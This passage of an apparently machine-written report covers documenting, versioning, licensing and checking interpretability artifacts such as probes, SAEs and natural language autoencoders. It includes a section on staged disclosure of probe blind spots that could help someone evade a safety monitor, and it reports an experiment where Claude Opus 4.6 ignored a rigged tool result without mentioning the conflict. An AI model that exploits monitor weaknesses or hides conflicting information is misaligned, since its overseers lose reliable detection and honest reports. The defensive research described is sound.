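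GRADE has also spread slowly. Siedler, Tangri and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty of evidence assessment in high‐impact medical journals*, examined 1,023 systematic reviews. The share that rated certainty by any method rose from 12.5% in 2014 to 54.3% in 2022. Most of the reviews that rated certainty used GRADE. Requiring GRADE seems to increase its use. Cochrane requires it, and all ten Cochrane reviews in *Systematic reviews on interventions for COVID-19 have rarely graded the certainty* used it, compared with 27 of the 167 others. These figures don't measure how well the reviews applied GRADE.

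Two other sets of rules provide more direct evidence. *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting* combines 50 studies of CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials. Journals that endorsed the checklist had better reporting on 25 of 27 measures, but only seven of the differences were statistically significant, and those journals may have had better reporting before they endorsed it.

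*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* tested a reporting checklist called ARRIVE at the journal PLOS ONE. The journal requested a completed checklist for 845 randomly assigned manuscripts on animal studies and handled another 844 as usual. No manuscript in either group met every requirement. Only one item improved, with adequate details of animal husbandry rising from 52.1% to 74.1% of manuscripts. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* cites a more encouraging result. After ten Nature journals made a checklist mandatory, their reporting improved relative to other journals.

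The evidence favours enforced rules over forms that are merely given to authors. Software could enforce some of the rules for artifacts, for example by blocking the export of an SAE unless its base-model revision and layer are recorded.

### False assurance and immature methods

Critics of such rules worry that a completed checklist makes weak work look sound, and this does happen. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined three papers with completed checklists and found that the checklists didn't match what the papers reported. Some important details, such as the animals' health, were missing or marked "not relevant".

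Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should set only minimum requirements and be one consideration among many. They add that nobody should trust an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

Another objection is that the field is too young or changes too fast for standards. The researchers answer that general approaches, such as steering, will outlast particular tools. They would keep the guidelines open to revision, and they think starting early will reveal disagreements while they are still manageable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds a safeguard by exempting exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them.

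The reply about immature methods is more convincing. A hurried reader may treat a fully ticked checklist as approval, whatever the guidelines advise. A worked example that users can run themselves offers better protection.

### Publishing corrections

Raising a probe's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 can change its decisions even though its weights stay the same. The version number should show this. One convention is to increase the first number whenever a user who follows the instructions could get a different output, and the second number for any other change. Raising the threshold would turn version 1.3 into 2.0, but adding a test result would turn it into 1.4.

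By this rule, correcting a wrong layer number on the card also calls for a new first number, although the weights are untouched. The change log could read:

> 2.0, 14 March. The card for versions 1.0 to 1.3 gave the layer as 20. The correct layer is 19. If you followed the card, your scores are unreliable and you should recompute them. The weights have not changed.

A changelog entry that describes the error helps users identify which results to doubt, which an entry reading only "fixed documentation" would not. Old versions should stay available because published findings depend on them. Lan and colleagues likewise suggest requiring version control for the published files, settings and training logs of model organisms.

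Loading a fixed revision protects users from unannounced changes, but it also prevents corrections from reaching them. The software that loads the artifact could avoid this by fetching the weights from the fixed revision and a short status file from the latest one. Without such a feature, users should check the artifact's page before they publish or act on a result.

Publishers often don't know who uses their artifact, because download counts don't identify users. They can post a correction wherever they announced the artifact and tell the maintainers of libraries and websites that list it. They should also contact anyone who has built on it. For example, kameshkanna's replica of kitft's explainer could still contain an error that kitft had already fixed.

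### Withdrawn and abandoned artifacts

When withdrawing a faulty artifact, it is usually better to keep it online and mark it as withdrawn, as journals normally do with retracted papers. Deleting it leaves existing copies in use and removes the page where their owners would look for an explanation. The notice should go at the top of the page and give the date, the affected versions, the reason, whether earlier results still hold, and any replacement. If a file contains malicious code or private data, the publisher should delete it but leave the notice up.

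A student who publishes a probe may leave the field within a year. The card should state how long the publisher expects to respond to failure reports and who, if anyone, will take over. Even a note such as "not maintained since May" is useful, because users then know not to wait for a fix.

If the licence allows it, someone other than the publisher can release a corrected copy of an artifact. The copy should have a new name and list the original's hash, so that users can tell the two apart. Libraries that list the artifact can add a warning even if nobody can reach the publisher. A company that relies on an abandoned artifact should keep its own copy of the files and documents and make one of its staff responsible for them.

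### Failures that could help someone evade a safeguard

Publishers can disclose most failures immediately, since a wrong layer number or a false feature label is unlikely to help anyone do harm. Disclosure is more difficult when a company uses the tool to catch misuse, because an exact description of a weakness could help someone evade the tool. The argument for delay is strongest when the weakness is easy to exploit and the company can fix it soon. It is weaker if the artifact is public, because anyone can then run it privately and search for inputs it misses.

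Security researchers face the same problem with software and often use *staged disclosure*, in which they report a flaw privately to the maker and publish the details later, commonly after 90 days. Someone who finds a failure in an artifact would first send the full details to the publisher and any companies known to rely on the artifact. The publisher would then release a general notice, such as "Version 2.0 misses about a third of harmful requests in one common format, so do not use it as your only safeguard." Users could act on the notice without learning which format was affected. The test inputs would follow once the companies had fixed the problem or the deadline had passed.

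Unlike many software flaws, a probe's blind spot may have no quick fix, and retraining the probe may not remove it. Delaying disclosure still gives companies time to add a second monitor or stop using the probe. A fixed deadline makes it harder for a publisher to hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous. If the details are still too risky to release at the deadline, the publisher should say so publicly and let an independent tester confirm the failure rate.

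## Stating the licence and the sources of the training data

An artifact's page on Hugging Face has one licence entry, but the artifact may depend on a model from one company, text from several datasets and descriptions generated by another company's model. Each can have its own terms. If the page gives only "Apache 2.0", a user can't tell whether that licence covers everything or just the publisher's own work.

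### Layers with separate terms

A publisher should state the terms of each of these layers:

- the base model, and the explainer's starting model if it is a different one;
- the text used for training;
- any labels or descriptions that another model wrote;
- the code for training and loading the artifact;
- the artifact's own weights.

AlexWortega comes close to this in the card for the Qwen3-1.7B explainer. The card lists Apache 2.0 as the licence for the weights and the base model, and ODC-BY, a database licence, for the web text. AlexWortega also warns that the training descriptions are subject to DeepSeek's terms because DeepSeek V3 generated them, but readers have to look up those terms themselves. Publishers can easily forget such terms because the descriptions are not part of the finished artifact.

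### What the licences require

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the first Mistral-7B are released under the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), which allows anyone to modify and sell them. People who republish either model can put different terms on their own changes, as long as they keep the original notices and pass on the contents of any NOTICE file.

Creative Commons' *Attribution 4.0 International* (CC BY 4.0) requires republishers to credit the creator. They can do this in any reasonable way, such as by linking to a page with all the details. They may not add terms that restrict what others can do with the original material.

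The ODC-BY licence, from Open Data Commons, has different rules for derivative databases and produced works. A *derivative database* is a filtered or rearranged copy of a database, and anyone who publishes one must do so under ODC-BY. A *produced work* is something made by using the database, such as an image or a text. It can have another licence but needs a notice of where the content came from. Open Data Commons doesn't mention model weights. They fit better as a produced work, because a user can't look up the original texts in them one by one.

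Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* apply to Gemma 3. They prohibit certain uses, and anyone who republishes the model must bind the next user to the same prohibitions. Google released the next generation, Gemma 4, under Apache 2.0 instead, according to noze's *Gemma 4 moves to Apache 2.0*. A publisher who makes the same SAE for both generations must therefore follow two sets of rules.

Meta's *LLAMA 3.3 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2024) also limits use, and companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released need separate permission. Republishers must display "Built with Llama". Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has the same conditions, but the republishing clause of Meta's *LLAMA 2 Community License* (2023) requires only that a copy of the agreement be included.

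| | Apache 2.0 | CC BY 4.0 | ODC-BY, produced work | Gemma terms | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence text | Copy | Copy or link | Link in the notice | Copy | Copy |
| Notices | Keep existing ones | Credit the creator and keep existing ones | Name the database | Notice file with set wording | Notice file with set wording |
| State what changed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Prohibited uses | None | None | None | Yes | Yes |
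| Rule for names | None | None | None | None | Start with "Llama" |

Meta requires any published AI model trained or improved with Llama or its outputs to have a name beginning with "Llama". This would apply to an explainer based on Qwen if Llama 3.3 had generated its training descriptions. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* keeps the rule.

Google, by contrast, claims no rights in Gemma's outputs. But if someone uses them to train another model to perform like Gemma, the Gemma terms apply to that model too. Google's *Gemma model variant naming & attribution guidelines* advise developers not to make "gemma" part of a model's own name, though they can add it afterwards, as in "modelname-gemma-4-31b". This advice is meant to avoid confusion and is not a licence condition.

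### Whether an artifact derives from its base model

Most of these duties apply to copies of the licensed files and to works derived from them. A fully fine-tuned text explainer such as kitft's verbalizer is clearly covered, because its weights are a modified copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's.

It is less clear whether an adapter is a derivative work of its base model. An adapter normally contains the small matrices *A* and *B* but not the base model's matrix *W*. Apache 2.0 excludes from derivative works anything that stays "separable from" the original or merely links to it by name. This describes an adapter well, since its configuration file names the base model and the user's software combines the two. But training fitted every number in *A* and *B* to *W*, and the adapter has no use without *W*. Merging the adapter into the base model certainly makes a modified copy of that model.

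Some adapter files also contain altered copies of whole layers of the base model, because the publisher retrained those layers alongside the adapter. *κ-LoRA* (Wang, Yong and colleagues, 2026) describes PiSSA, a method that takes the starting values of *A* and *B* from the strongest directions in *W*. Such an adapter begins as a compressed piece of the base model, so the argument that it copies nothing is much weaker.

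A probe or an SAE contains newly trained weights. The best argument against calling it a derivative of the base model is that it includes no part of that model and can't be used in its place. It is more like a set of measurements of the model than a new version of it. The argument for calling it a derivative is that its training data came from running the model and it works only with that model.

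Google's definition of a derivative in the Gemma licence includes "works based on Gemma", which is broad enough to cover an SAE. It also includes models that copy Gemma's patterns to perform similarly, but this part probably doesn't apply to an SAE, which rebuilds activations and can't write text. The definition excludes Gemma's outputs. Activations might count as outputs, which would help publishers of activation datasets more than publishers of SAEs.

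Llama's naming rule may apply to an SAE even if the SAE is not a derivative. The rule refers to "outputs or results" of Llama, and activations are at least results of running it. A probe with a few thousand weights is less clearly an "AI model" in Meta's sense.

It is uncertain how far copyright protects model weights, because software computes them rather than a person writing them. CC BY 4.0 applies only where the user would otherwise need permission under copyright or similar rights. Google and Meta don't rely on copyright alone, because their terms say that anyone who uses the models agrees to the terms. Someone who downloaded Gemma to train an SAE may therefore have contractual duties even if copyright doesn't protect the weights.

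If an SAE for Gemma 3 is a derivative, its publisher must pass on Google's use restrictions, which CC BY 4.0 doesn't contain. Google could also end the agreement with a publisher who broke the terms, and the publisher would then have to delete the SAE. By comparison, a person who breaches CC BY 4.0 gets the licence back automatically if they fix the problem within 30 days of discovering it.

### How publishers label their artifacts

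Google DeepMind published the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs under CC BY 4.0, although the Gemma 3 models have their own terms. Google owns the rights in Gemma and can license its own SAEs however it likes, so its choice doesn't show that other people may release Gemma SAEs under the same licence.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, had no such freedom with Meta's models. Its *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* has the Llama 3.3 licence and a name that starts with "Llama". This choice is better evidence of what a cautious outsider does, but it doesn't establish that Meta's terms required it.

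Wang and colleagues take the cautious view that each adapter inherits the licence of its base model, although they describe their adapters as increments to a frozen base and say that they release none of its weights. The adapters therefore come under several licences, depending on whether the base was a Llama 2, Gemma, Mistral or other model. They also list the licence of every training and test dataset. For one bundle, which is labelled Apache 2.0 but includes two datasets under the MIT licence, they list the licence of each dataset inside it as well.

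kitft used one method for Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, but only the Llama pair has names that begin with the base model's name, as Meta requires. According to SourcePulse's *natural_language_autoencoders by kitft*, the code is under Apache 2.0, while the Gemma and Llama explainers have the licences of their base models.

For a probe or an SAE, a sensible compromise is to include the base model's licence and notices as a precaution and to state that the legal position is unclear. This adds only a few text files. But applying the base model's use restrictions to the artifact may prevent some people from using it, so a publisher who does this should explain the choice on the card. A company that plans to sell a product containing the artifact needs legal advice.

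### How licence information gets lost

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections that developers use for fine-tuning. With guidance from legal and AI experts, its annotators traced each dataset's sources, licence and conditions. The audit found that developers increasingly put software licences on data. These licences can be a poor fit for data. Apache 2.0, for instance, has rules for the source code and compiled form of a work, but none for a model trained on it.

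*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face have their training datasets listed in the metadata. Erfan and colleagues found a higher share among more popular models, but users of most models still can't check whether the training data's licence agrees with the model's. For example, a developer might label a model as MIT-licensed after training it on a dataset whose licence requires adaptations to keep the same terms.

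Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences through 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers dropped restrictive clauses by choosing a permissive licence. *Don't Trust the Label* reports that only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application kept a licence written specifically for AI models. Some of these licences prohibit uses such as surveillance.

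Not all of these changes are violations. A developer can put an MIT licence on a program's code and have the program download a Llama model when it runs, without distributing the model. But a user who sees only the MIT label may never learn about Meta's restrictions. A repository that contains a probe and its loading code can mislead people in the same way.

Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that checks almost 200 licence clauses, and they report that it can solve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. Such software could also check artifacts, but only if the publisher names the training text, because the software needs the upstream licences as input.

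A release can have a correct licence label but lack the documents that republishers need. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 releases labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD from 15 of the most followed organisations on Hugging Face. Only seven (1.5%) included both the licence text and a copyright notice. None of the 116 releases from Google or the 133 from Meta included the licence text. When an owner leaves out both, republishers have no copyright notice to pass on and have to find the licence text elsewhere, although the owner isn't breaching its own licence.

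### Personal data

ODC-BY and CC BY 4.0 don't cover other people's privacy rights, so permission to copy a dataset under either licence doesn't include permission to expose the people in it. This matters for artifacts because researchers often train them on real conversations with chatbots. kitft used WildChat-1M, a collection of such conversations. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* says that the company's SAEs build on earlier work with LMSYS-Chat-1M, another such collection.

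How much of its training data an artifact can reveal depends on its type. A linear probe has too few weights to store much text, but a text explainer with billions of parameters could memorise a passage and repeat it. An SAE's weights don't contain passages, but its publisher often displays the passages that activate each feature most strongly. If a feature responds mainly to one person's name or to phone numbers, those passages will contain details that should stay private.

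A dataset of activations from private messages needs the same care as the messages, even if it leaves out the text, because someone could use an activation oracle to recover part of the text.

The safest text to display as an example is text the publisher wrote for the purpose. For other text, software can search for names, addresses and account numbers, and a person should read whatever remains. Replacing a name changes the tokens and the activations after them, so the publisher should then rerun the model on the edited passage and display the new values.

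The card should also give the revision of each training dataset and a contact for removal requests. If the owner of a dataset later deletes a conversation, readers can use the revision to check whether the artifact could have been trained on it. Deleting a displayed passage is easy, but removing its influence from trained weights normally requires retraining.

### A procedure for publishers

The publisher can collect most of this information before training, when it is easiest to change a source with unsuitable terms.

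1. List every model, dataset and piece of code, with its revision, and save a copy of each licence. Google last changed the Gemma terms in April 2026, so a link may later lead to different wording.
2. Check where each dataset came from. If it is a filtered copy of another dataset, record that dataset's licence too.
3. Name every model that wrote labels, descriptions or training examples, and read its terms on using outputs for training.
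4. State whether the artifact contains copies of base-model weights, changes to them or only new weights.
5. Include all the required licence texts and notices, and check that the licence for the artifact doesn't conflict with them.
6. Check published examples and datasets for personal data.
7. Write "unknown" where information is missing. *Don't Trust the Label* advises users to treat a missing upstream licence as a risk, just like a conflict, and an honest gap tells them where to look.

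### One explainer with three upstream sources

Suppose a developer wants to publish a 4-bit version of kitft's verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. kitft's card lists the licences of the base model and the two datasets the training data came from, which is more than most publishers provide. The developer still has to resolve two points.

| Layer | Source | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Apache 2.0 |
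| Training text | WildChat-1M | ODC-BY |
| Training text | Ultra-FineWeb, a filtered version of FineWeb | Apache 2.0 for Ultra-FineWeb and ODC-BY for FineWeb, according to kitft |
| Training descriptions | Not on the card | Not on the card |
| Explainer weights | kitft | Apache 2.0 |

kitft lists Ultra-FineWeb under Apache 2.0, but AlexWortega lists it under ODC-BY. A filtered version of an ODC-BY database such as FineWeb is normally a derivative database, which its publisher must release under ODC-BY, so the Apache label may be wrong. The developer can cover both possibilities, without settling which label is right, by including an ODC-BY notice for FineWeb as well as the Apache licence.

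The second is the source of the training descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them in the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published, but the card doesn't show whether it also wrote them for this explainer. The developer should ask kitft and record the source as unconfirmed until kitft answers.

Apache 2.0 also requires a notice on every changed file. People can't read a notice inside a file of weights, so the developer should put it in the README next to the file. The finished statement could read:

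> This is a 4-bit version of kitft/nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av, which kitft fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. We changed all the weight files by quantizing them. The weights are under Apache 2.0 (see LICENSE). This model contains information from WildChat-1M which is made available under the ODC Attribution License. It also contains information from FineWeb which is made available under the ODC Attribution License. kitft used Ultra-FineWeb, a filtered version of FineWeb that kitft lists under Apache 2.0. We have not confirmed which model wrote the training descriptions. We publish no training text and have not tested whether the explainer repeats any.

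The statement should link the names of the two datasets and the licence to their pages, and give the revision of kitft's files. If the developer chose kitft's explainer for Gemma 3 12B instead, the package would also need the Gemma terms, Google's notice and a binding provision on prohibited uses. For the Llama 3.3 explainer, it would need Meta's agreement and notice, the words "Built with Llama", and a name that starts with "Llama".

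## Filling in and judging a documentation record

The record below is a proposal that no standards body, conference or hosting site has adopted. It combines entries from model cards, datasheets and component lists with the details that cause the most trouble when they are missing, such as the layer and the scaling. Nine fields apply to every artifact, and each kind of artifact has a few more.

"Not tested" and "unknown" count as entries, but an empty field does not.

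### The common core

| Field | Minimum entry | What software can do | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version, kind of artifact, publisher, date | Fill it in | Whether a change needs a new version number |
| Base model | Repository, revision, numerical precision | Fill it in during training and compare it with the user's model | Whether results carry over to another version |
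| Attachment settings | Layer and place, tokens, scaling, prompt, and one worked example | Fill in the settings and rerun the example | Whether the example resembles real use |
| Training data | Sources with revisions, a list of held-out items, and who or what wrote the labels | Record the sources and save the list | What the labels mean |
| Validation | Test data, formula, sample size, result, and a simple baseline | Compute the figures | Whether the test supports the claim |
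| Failure cases | A random sample of outputs, known failures, unsuitable uses | Draw the sample | Which outputs are wrong |
| Licence | The artifact's licence and those of its sources | Look for missing files and conflicts | What unclear terms mean |
| Hashes | SHA-256 of every file | All of it | Nothing |
| Maintainer | A contact and an end date for support | Check that the entry isn't empty | Who will answer |

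Hugging Face expects a full model card to need a developer, a project organizer and someone who studies how technology affects society. The publisher of a probe may have to fill all three roles, so it makes sense to automate as much as possible. The repository *qwen3.6 27b nla rl*, for example, contains one file with the layer, token numbers and prompts, another with the training settings, and a third with the history of the score. A training program can write all three files automatically.

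The validation section can also be short. The card *nla phi4 universal ar v2* gives the essentials in two rows. The explainer and its reconstructor scored 0.587 on 50 held-out texts, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.62. The reconstructor scored 0.676 when given reference descriptions instead of the explainer's, so most of the remaining error would persist even if the explainer's descriptions were as good as the reference ones.

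### Additions for each kind

| Kind | Additional entries |
|---|---|
| Probe | Labelling rule, score formula, threshold, and both error rates at that threshold |
| SAE | L0, explained variance, the three losses, dead features with the number of tokens tested, and the source of any feature labels |
| Text explainer | Starting model, output settings, results with shuffled and missing activations, and the share of false claims |
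| Adapter | Scale, total norm, and scores with and without the adapter on its own task and on others. For a model organism, also the flaw, its trigger and how often it appears |

An artifact of two kinds, such as an explainer distributed as an adapter, needs both sets.

Output settings are easy to overlook, but they can determine whether an explainer is useful. *srt-nla-av-v1*, an explainer for Qwen2.5-7B, scored about 0.92 on its publisher's scale when using the best of 64 attempts. It scored about 0.26 with *greedy decoding*, where the model always picks the most likely next token. That is worse than an untrained baseline that looks up the nearest known activation. The publisher put both scores at the top of the card.

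### Three real cards

The table applies the record to three cards for natural language autoencoders (NLAs). kitft published the original verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct-NLA-L18*, by andyx10, covers a much smaller model. anicka's explainer handles all 28 layers of the 7B model. "Partial" means the card has only some of the minimum entry. The marks cover the text of each card on the date shown, not the licence tags that Hugging Face displays above it.

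| Field | kitft, 26 July 2026 | andyx10, 24 July 2026 | anicka, 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Partial: no version number | Partial: no version number | Partial: no version number |
| Base model | Partial: no revision | Partial: no revision | Partial: no revision |
| Attachment settings | Partial: layer only, the rest in linked files | Partial: ambiguous layer number | Present, with the prompt's wording in linked code |
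| Worked example | Absent, but in linked files | Present | Partial: code without expected output |
| Training data | Partial: text sources only | Partial: "FineWeb" only | Partial: corpus and held-out list |
| Validation | Partial: training-set score only | Partial: undefined score | Partial: no simple baseline |
| Failure cases | Absent, with general limits in the paper | Partial: examples without rates | Partial: limits without rates |
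| Licence | Present | Not in the text | Not in the text |
| Hashes | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Maintainer | Partial: authors named, contact in the paper | Absent | Partial: linked project |
| Starting model | Present | Present | Present |
| Output settings | Absent, but in the paper | Present | Present |
| Shuffled or missing activations | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Share of false claims | Absent, measured for Claude in the paper | Absent | Absent |

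All three publishers left out the base model's revision, although it takes seconds to copy. The 1.5B model's repository shows a short identifier for each change, such as 2fd5061 for an update to the licence and README (Qwen, 2024).

The "not in the text" entries for licences are probably harmless. Featherless, a company that hosts models, lists a sibling of andyx10's explainer under Apache 2.0 in *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct-NLA-L18-av* (2026). Another explainer, anicka's *nla-qwen3-4b-v2*, has an Apache 2.0 tag above the card.

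For a user who follows the links, kitft's card is better than it looks in the table. According to ToolHunter's unofficial summary of kitft's code, each explainer comes with a file containing the prompt, token numbers and scale, and users are instructed to load that file instead of copying numbers. This is good practice because the explainer is sensitive to the scale, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report. They suggest starting with a length around the 75th percentile for the layer's activations.

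The missing failure cases matter more. The paper's detailed study of false claims used the explainer for Claude Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show how often the Qwen explainer makes them. The researchers also saw explainers work well on other fine-tuned versions of a model but didn't study this carefully. For kitft's explainer, the accurate entry under "other versions" is "not tested".

andyx10's card has an easily missed ambiguity about which hidden state to use. It directs users to `hidden_states[18]`, described as the output of block 18. Entry 0 is the first layer's input, so entry 18 is the output of the eighteenth block. That is block 18 if counting starts at 1, but the card also describes the reconstructor as keeping layers 0 to 18, which counts from 0. With counting from 0, block 18's output is entry 19, so the right entry could be 18 or 19.

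The card from andyx10 also shows the explainer's output for every token of the question "What's the capital of the country containing Dallas?", along with the scale and the use of greedy decoding. The table starts at "What", which suggests that the question was entered as plain text without a chat template. Most of the outputs are poor. At "capital", for instance, the explainer describes a city where a conference will be held. A user can run the question with entry 18 and then with entry 19, and see which reproduces the published outputs, allowing for a word or two of difference between computers.

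Bad outputs are more useful than good ones for checking that a user has connected the same explainer in the same way. Many explainers would associate "Dallas" with a city, but few others would describe a method for making a type of beer at the word "the". The card's sample code is less useful for this check because it puts random numbers where the activation should go.

The scale in andyx10's card is 1.01256, whereas anicka's users set the vector's length to 150. Someone who used anicka's number with andyx10's explainer would insert a vector about 148 times too long.

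anicka's card comes with a file listing 528 held-out texts. With it, users can test the explainer on texts it shouldn't have seen and check the publisher's records. In *nla-qwen2.5-7b-universal-ar*, anicka documents the matching reconstructor separately and gives a count of about 148,000 training pairs across 28 layers. That works out to nearly 5,300 texts, about the size of the entire corpus, although training should have left out 528 of them. anicka probably counted the pairs before removing the held-out ones, and a user can check this with the list and the training code.

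The card also includes a warning that the training texts were safety-filtered, so descriptions of harmful or manipulative content will be weaker. An auditor looking for deception should give this warning more weight than the average score.

*nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av v2*, anicka's earlier card for a single-layer explainer, goes further. It compares the explainer's output with kitft's on seven texts and marks two of anicka's own outputs as wrong. It also reports a check with kitft's reconstructor, which anicka had no part in training. On 100 held-out samples, that reconstructor matched the description to the right activation rather than a wrong one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With anicka's own reconstructor, the cosine was 0.806 for right activations and 0.711 for wrong ones, so the 0.806 alone would make the descriptions seem far better than they are.

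Download counts don't track the quality of the card. In the month before the date in the table, kitft's verbalizer was downloaded 1,912 times and anicka's all-layer explainer 13 times.

### A user's order of checks

The quickest checks should come first, because they can make the others unnecessary. The times are rough estimates for someone who already has the base model running.

1. **Read the record (10 minutes).** Look for the base model, the settings and any contradictions. Simple arithmetic helps. The depth percentages in anicka's score table, for example, all agree with the card's rounding rule.
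2. **Compare the files (10 minutes).** Check hashes, dimensions and the declared base model, and compute the norm of an adapter. The norm can't replace the base-model check. In a set of four Mistral adapters that Aharon and colleagues examined, two declared an older version, and both passed the norm check.
3. **Run the worked example (up to an hour).** If the publisher didn't supply one, ask for it.
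4. **Try known answers and shuffled activations (a few hours).** Include cases where the right answer is "nothing".
5. **Test on labelled data from the intended use (days).** Measure both kinds of error, and compare with a method that reads only the text.
6. **Confirm important findings with a different method (days or weeks).** An audit might use probes, changes to the prompt or a search of the training data.

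If any of the first three steps fails, the user should stop until they find the cause. Results from step 5 are meaningless if the artifact is on the wrong layer. If the publisher doesn't answer and another artifact does the same job, switching to it usually takes less work than finding the settings by trial and error.

A good reconstruction score is no reason to skip steps 4 to 6. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an explainer for Qwen2.5-7B that started from entirely implausible descriptions. After training, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible, yet the reconstruction was nearly as accurate as with explainers that started from plausible descriptions.

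### How much evidence each use needs

For exploration, the first three steps are enough. A false lead wastes an afternoon, and the researcher will test any promising idea anyway. A hosted explainer can avoid the connection problem. Neuronpedia offers two of Anthropic's NLAs, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. It allows each user 120 requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each, or up to 1,920 tokens an hour, which is enough for a few short conversations.

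**Published research** also needs steps 4 and 5, and step 6 for any claim about what a model was thinking. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic question whose answer was 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result. The researchers checked this by tracing which internal features affected the answer, and the trace also showed the earlier result outweighing the tool's.

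If software grades the explanations, the software should be tested too. In one study that measured whether Claude suspected it was being evaluated, two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the software on 97% of them. A paper should also give the exact revisions of the artifact and the base model, because others need them to repeat the work.

**Monitoring a deployed model** needs the most evidence, because software may act on an output before anyone reads it. The company has to measure both error rates on its own traffic at the threshold it will use. It must repeat the tests whenever the base model, its precision or its prompt changes, and it needs a second safeguard for cases the monitor misses. Even a complete record from the publisher can't supply these results. Lan and colleagues similarly say that many interpretability findings go unused in medical AI and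 autonomous systems because nobody can certify them.

Cost also limits the choice of monitor. An NLA is too expensive for a constant watch on every transcript, but a linear probe isn't.

### What to leave out when time is short

Training kameshkanna's replica for 9.5 hours on one processor cost $25. At the same hourly price per processor, the joint training of the Gemma 3 27B explainer, which took 1.5 days on 16 processors, would cost about $1,500. Users who can't make sense of the replica can train their own, but few would retrain the Gemma explainer. A full record therefore matters more when an artifact is expensive to train.

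It also grows with the number of users. If one in 100 of the 1,912 downloads of kitft's verbalizer came from a new user who spent half an hour looking for a setting, those users together lost about 9.5 hours in a month. Writing the settings on the card would take kitft a few minutes. An explainer with 13 downloads doesn't justify days of extra testing, but its publisher can still use software to fill in half the record.

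Publishers who are short of time should first drop the work that users can do later. They can omit tests on other versions of the base model, comparisons with rival artifacts, and scores for every layer, as long as the record marks each as "not tested". Next, they can omit the measured failure rate if they upload 50 random outputs for others to grade. A link to the paper can replace a long description of the method.

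The fields to keep are those that only the publisher can supply: the base model's revision, the settings, one worked example, the source of the labels, the failures the publisher has already seen, and the list of held-out items. Saving that list before training takes one line of code, and if the publisher loses it, nobody can reconstruct a clean test set with certainty.

### What hosting sites and libraries could enforce

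Stalnaker (2025), in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, examined 760,460 models and called for automatic validation and checks for inconsistencies. Some of these checks exist. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the library checks a card when a publisher uploads it and stops with an error if the check fails. The website's checks are less strict. Hugging Face hosts the page *Example Model* with a warning that its metadata is empty or missing.

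To extend this check to artifacts, Hugging Face would first need labels for probes, SAEs and text explainers. An upload with one of these labels would have to include a base-model revision and a layer. Publishers wouldn't have to type in the revision and layer, because many libraries already add metadata during an upload.

Such labels could also prevent misleading instructions. The automatic loading instructions on andyx10's page consist of the message "Task type is invalid", and those on anicka's page treat the explainer as an ordinary text generator. Hugging Face lets developers register their library so that the site displays its code. The maintainers of the NLA software could do this once for everyone.

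Other hosting companies add their own errors. Featherless advertises the sibling of andyx10's explainer as a text generator that supports tool calling. It also states that the model scales the activation internally, whereas in andyx10's instructions the user's code does this. Featherless offers kitft's verbalizer at 8-bit precision, which kitft's card doesn't mention. A host that changes the precision should display the change next to the publisher's test results, since those results may no longer apply.

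Loading libraries are the best place for strict checks, because they have access to both the artifact and the base model. Before returning any output, a library could:

- compare the base model's file hashes with the record, which avoids false alarms about identical copies under another name;
- take the layer, scaling and prompt from the settings file;
- run the worked example and compare the result;
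- save both revisions with the user's output.

The last step is already fairly common in other software. NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel, for instance, records which revision of a configuration it downloaded, so a later update can't change what it reads. Researchers often have good reasons to try an artifact on another version, so the library should let them override a failed check and should record the override.

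Outside testers could fill in some of the validation field. Hugging Face lets anyone submit a model's score on a supported benchmark, and displays it with a "community" badge. Testers may have little to submit for NLAs yet, because in May 2026 Neuronpedia was still asking for reliable tests that publishers can't easily game.

Software can detect when one card names two different base models, but not when a deception probe's labels actually record obedience. People also fill mandatory fields with filler, as the placeholder descriptions on Hugging Face show. It would be sensible for hosting sites to accept incomplete records with a visible warning, and for loading libraries to refuse by default to load an artifact if its record omits the base model or the settings. A student could still publish a rough probe, but a company would have to deliberately turn off a check to use it.
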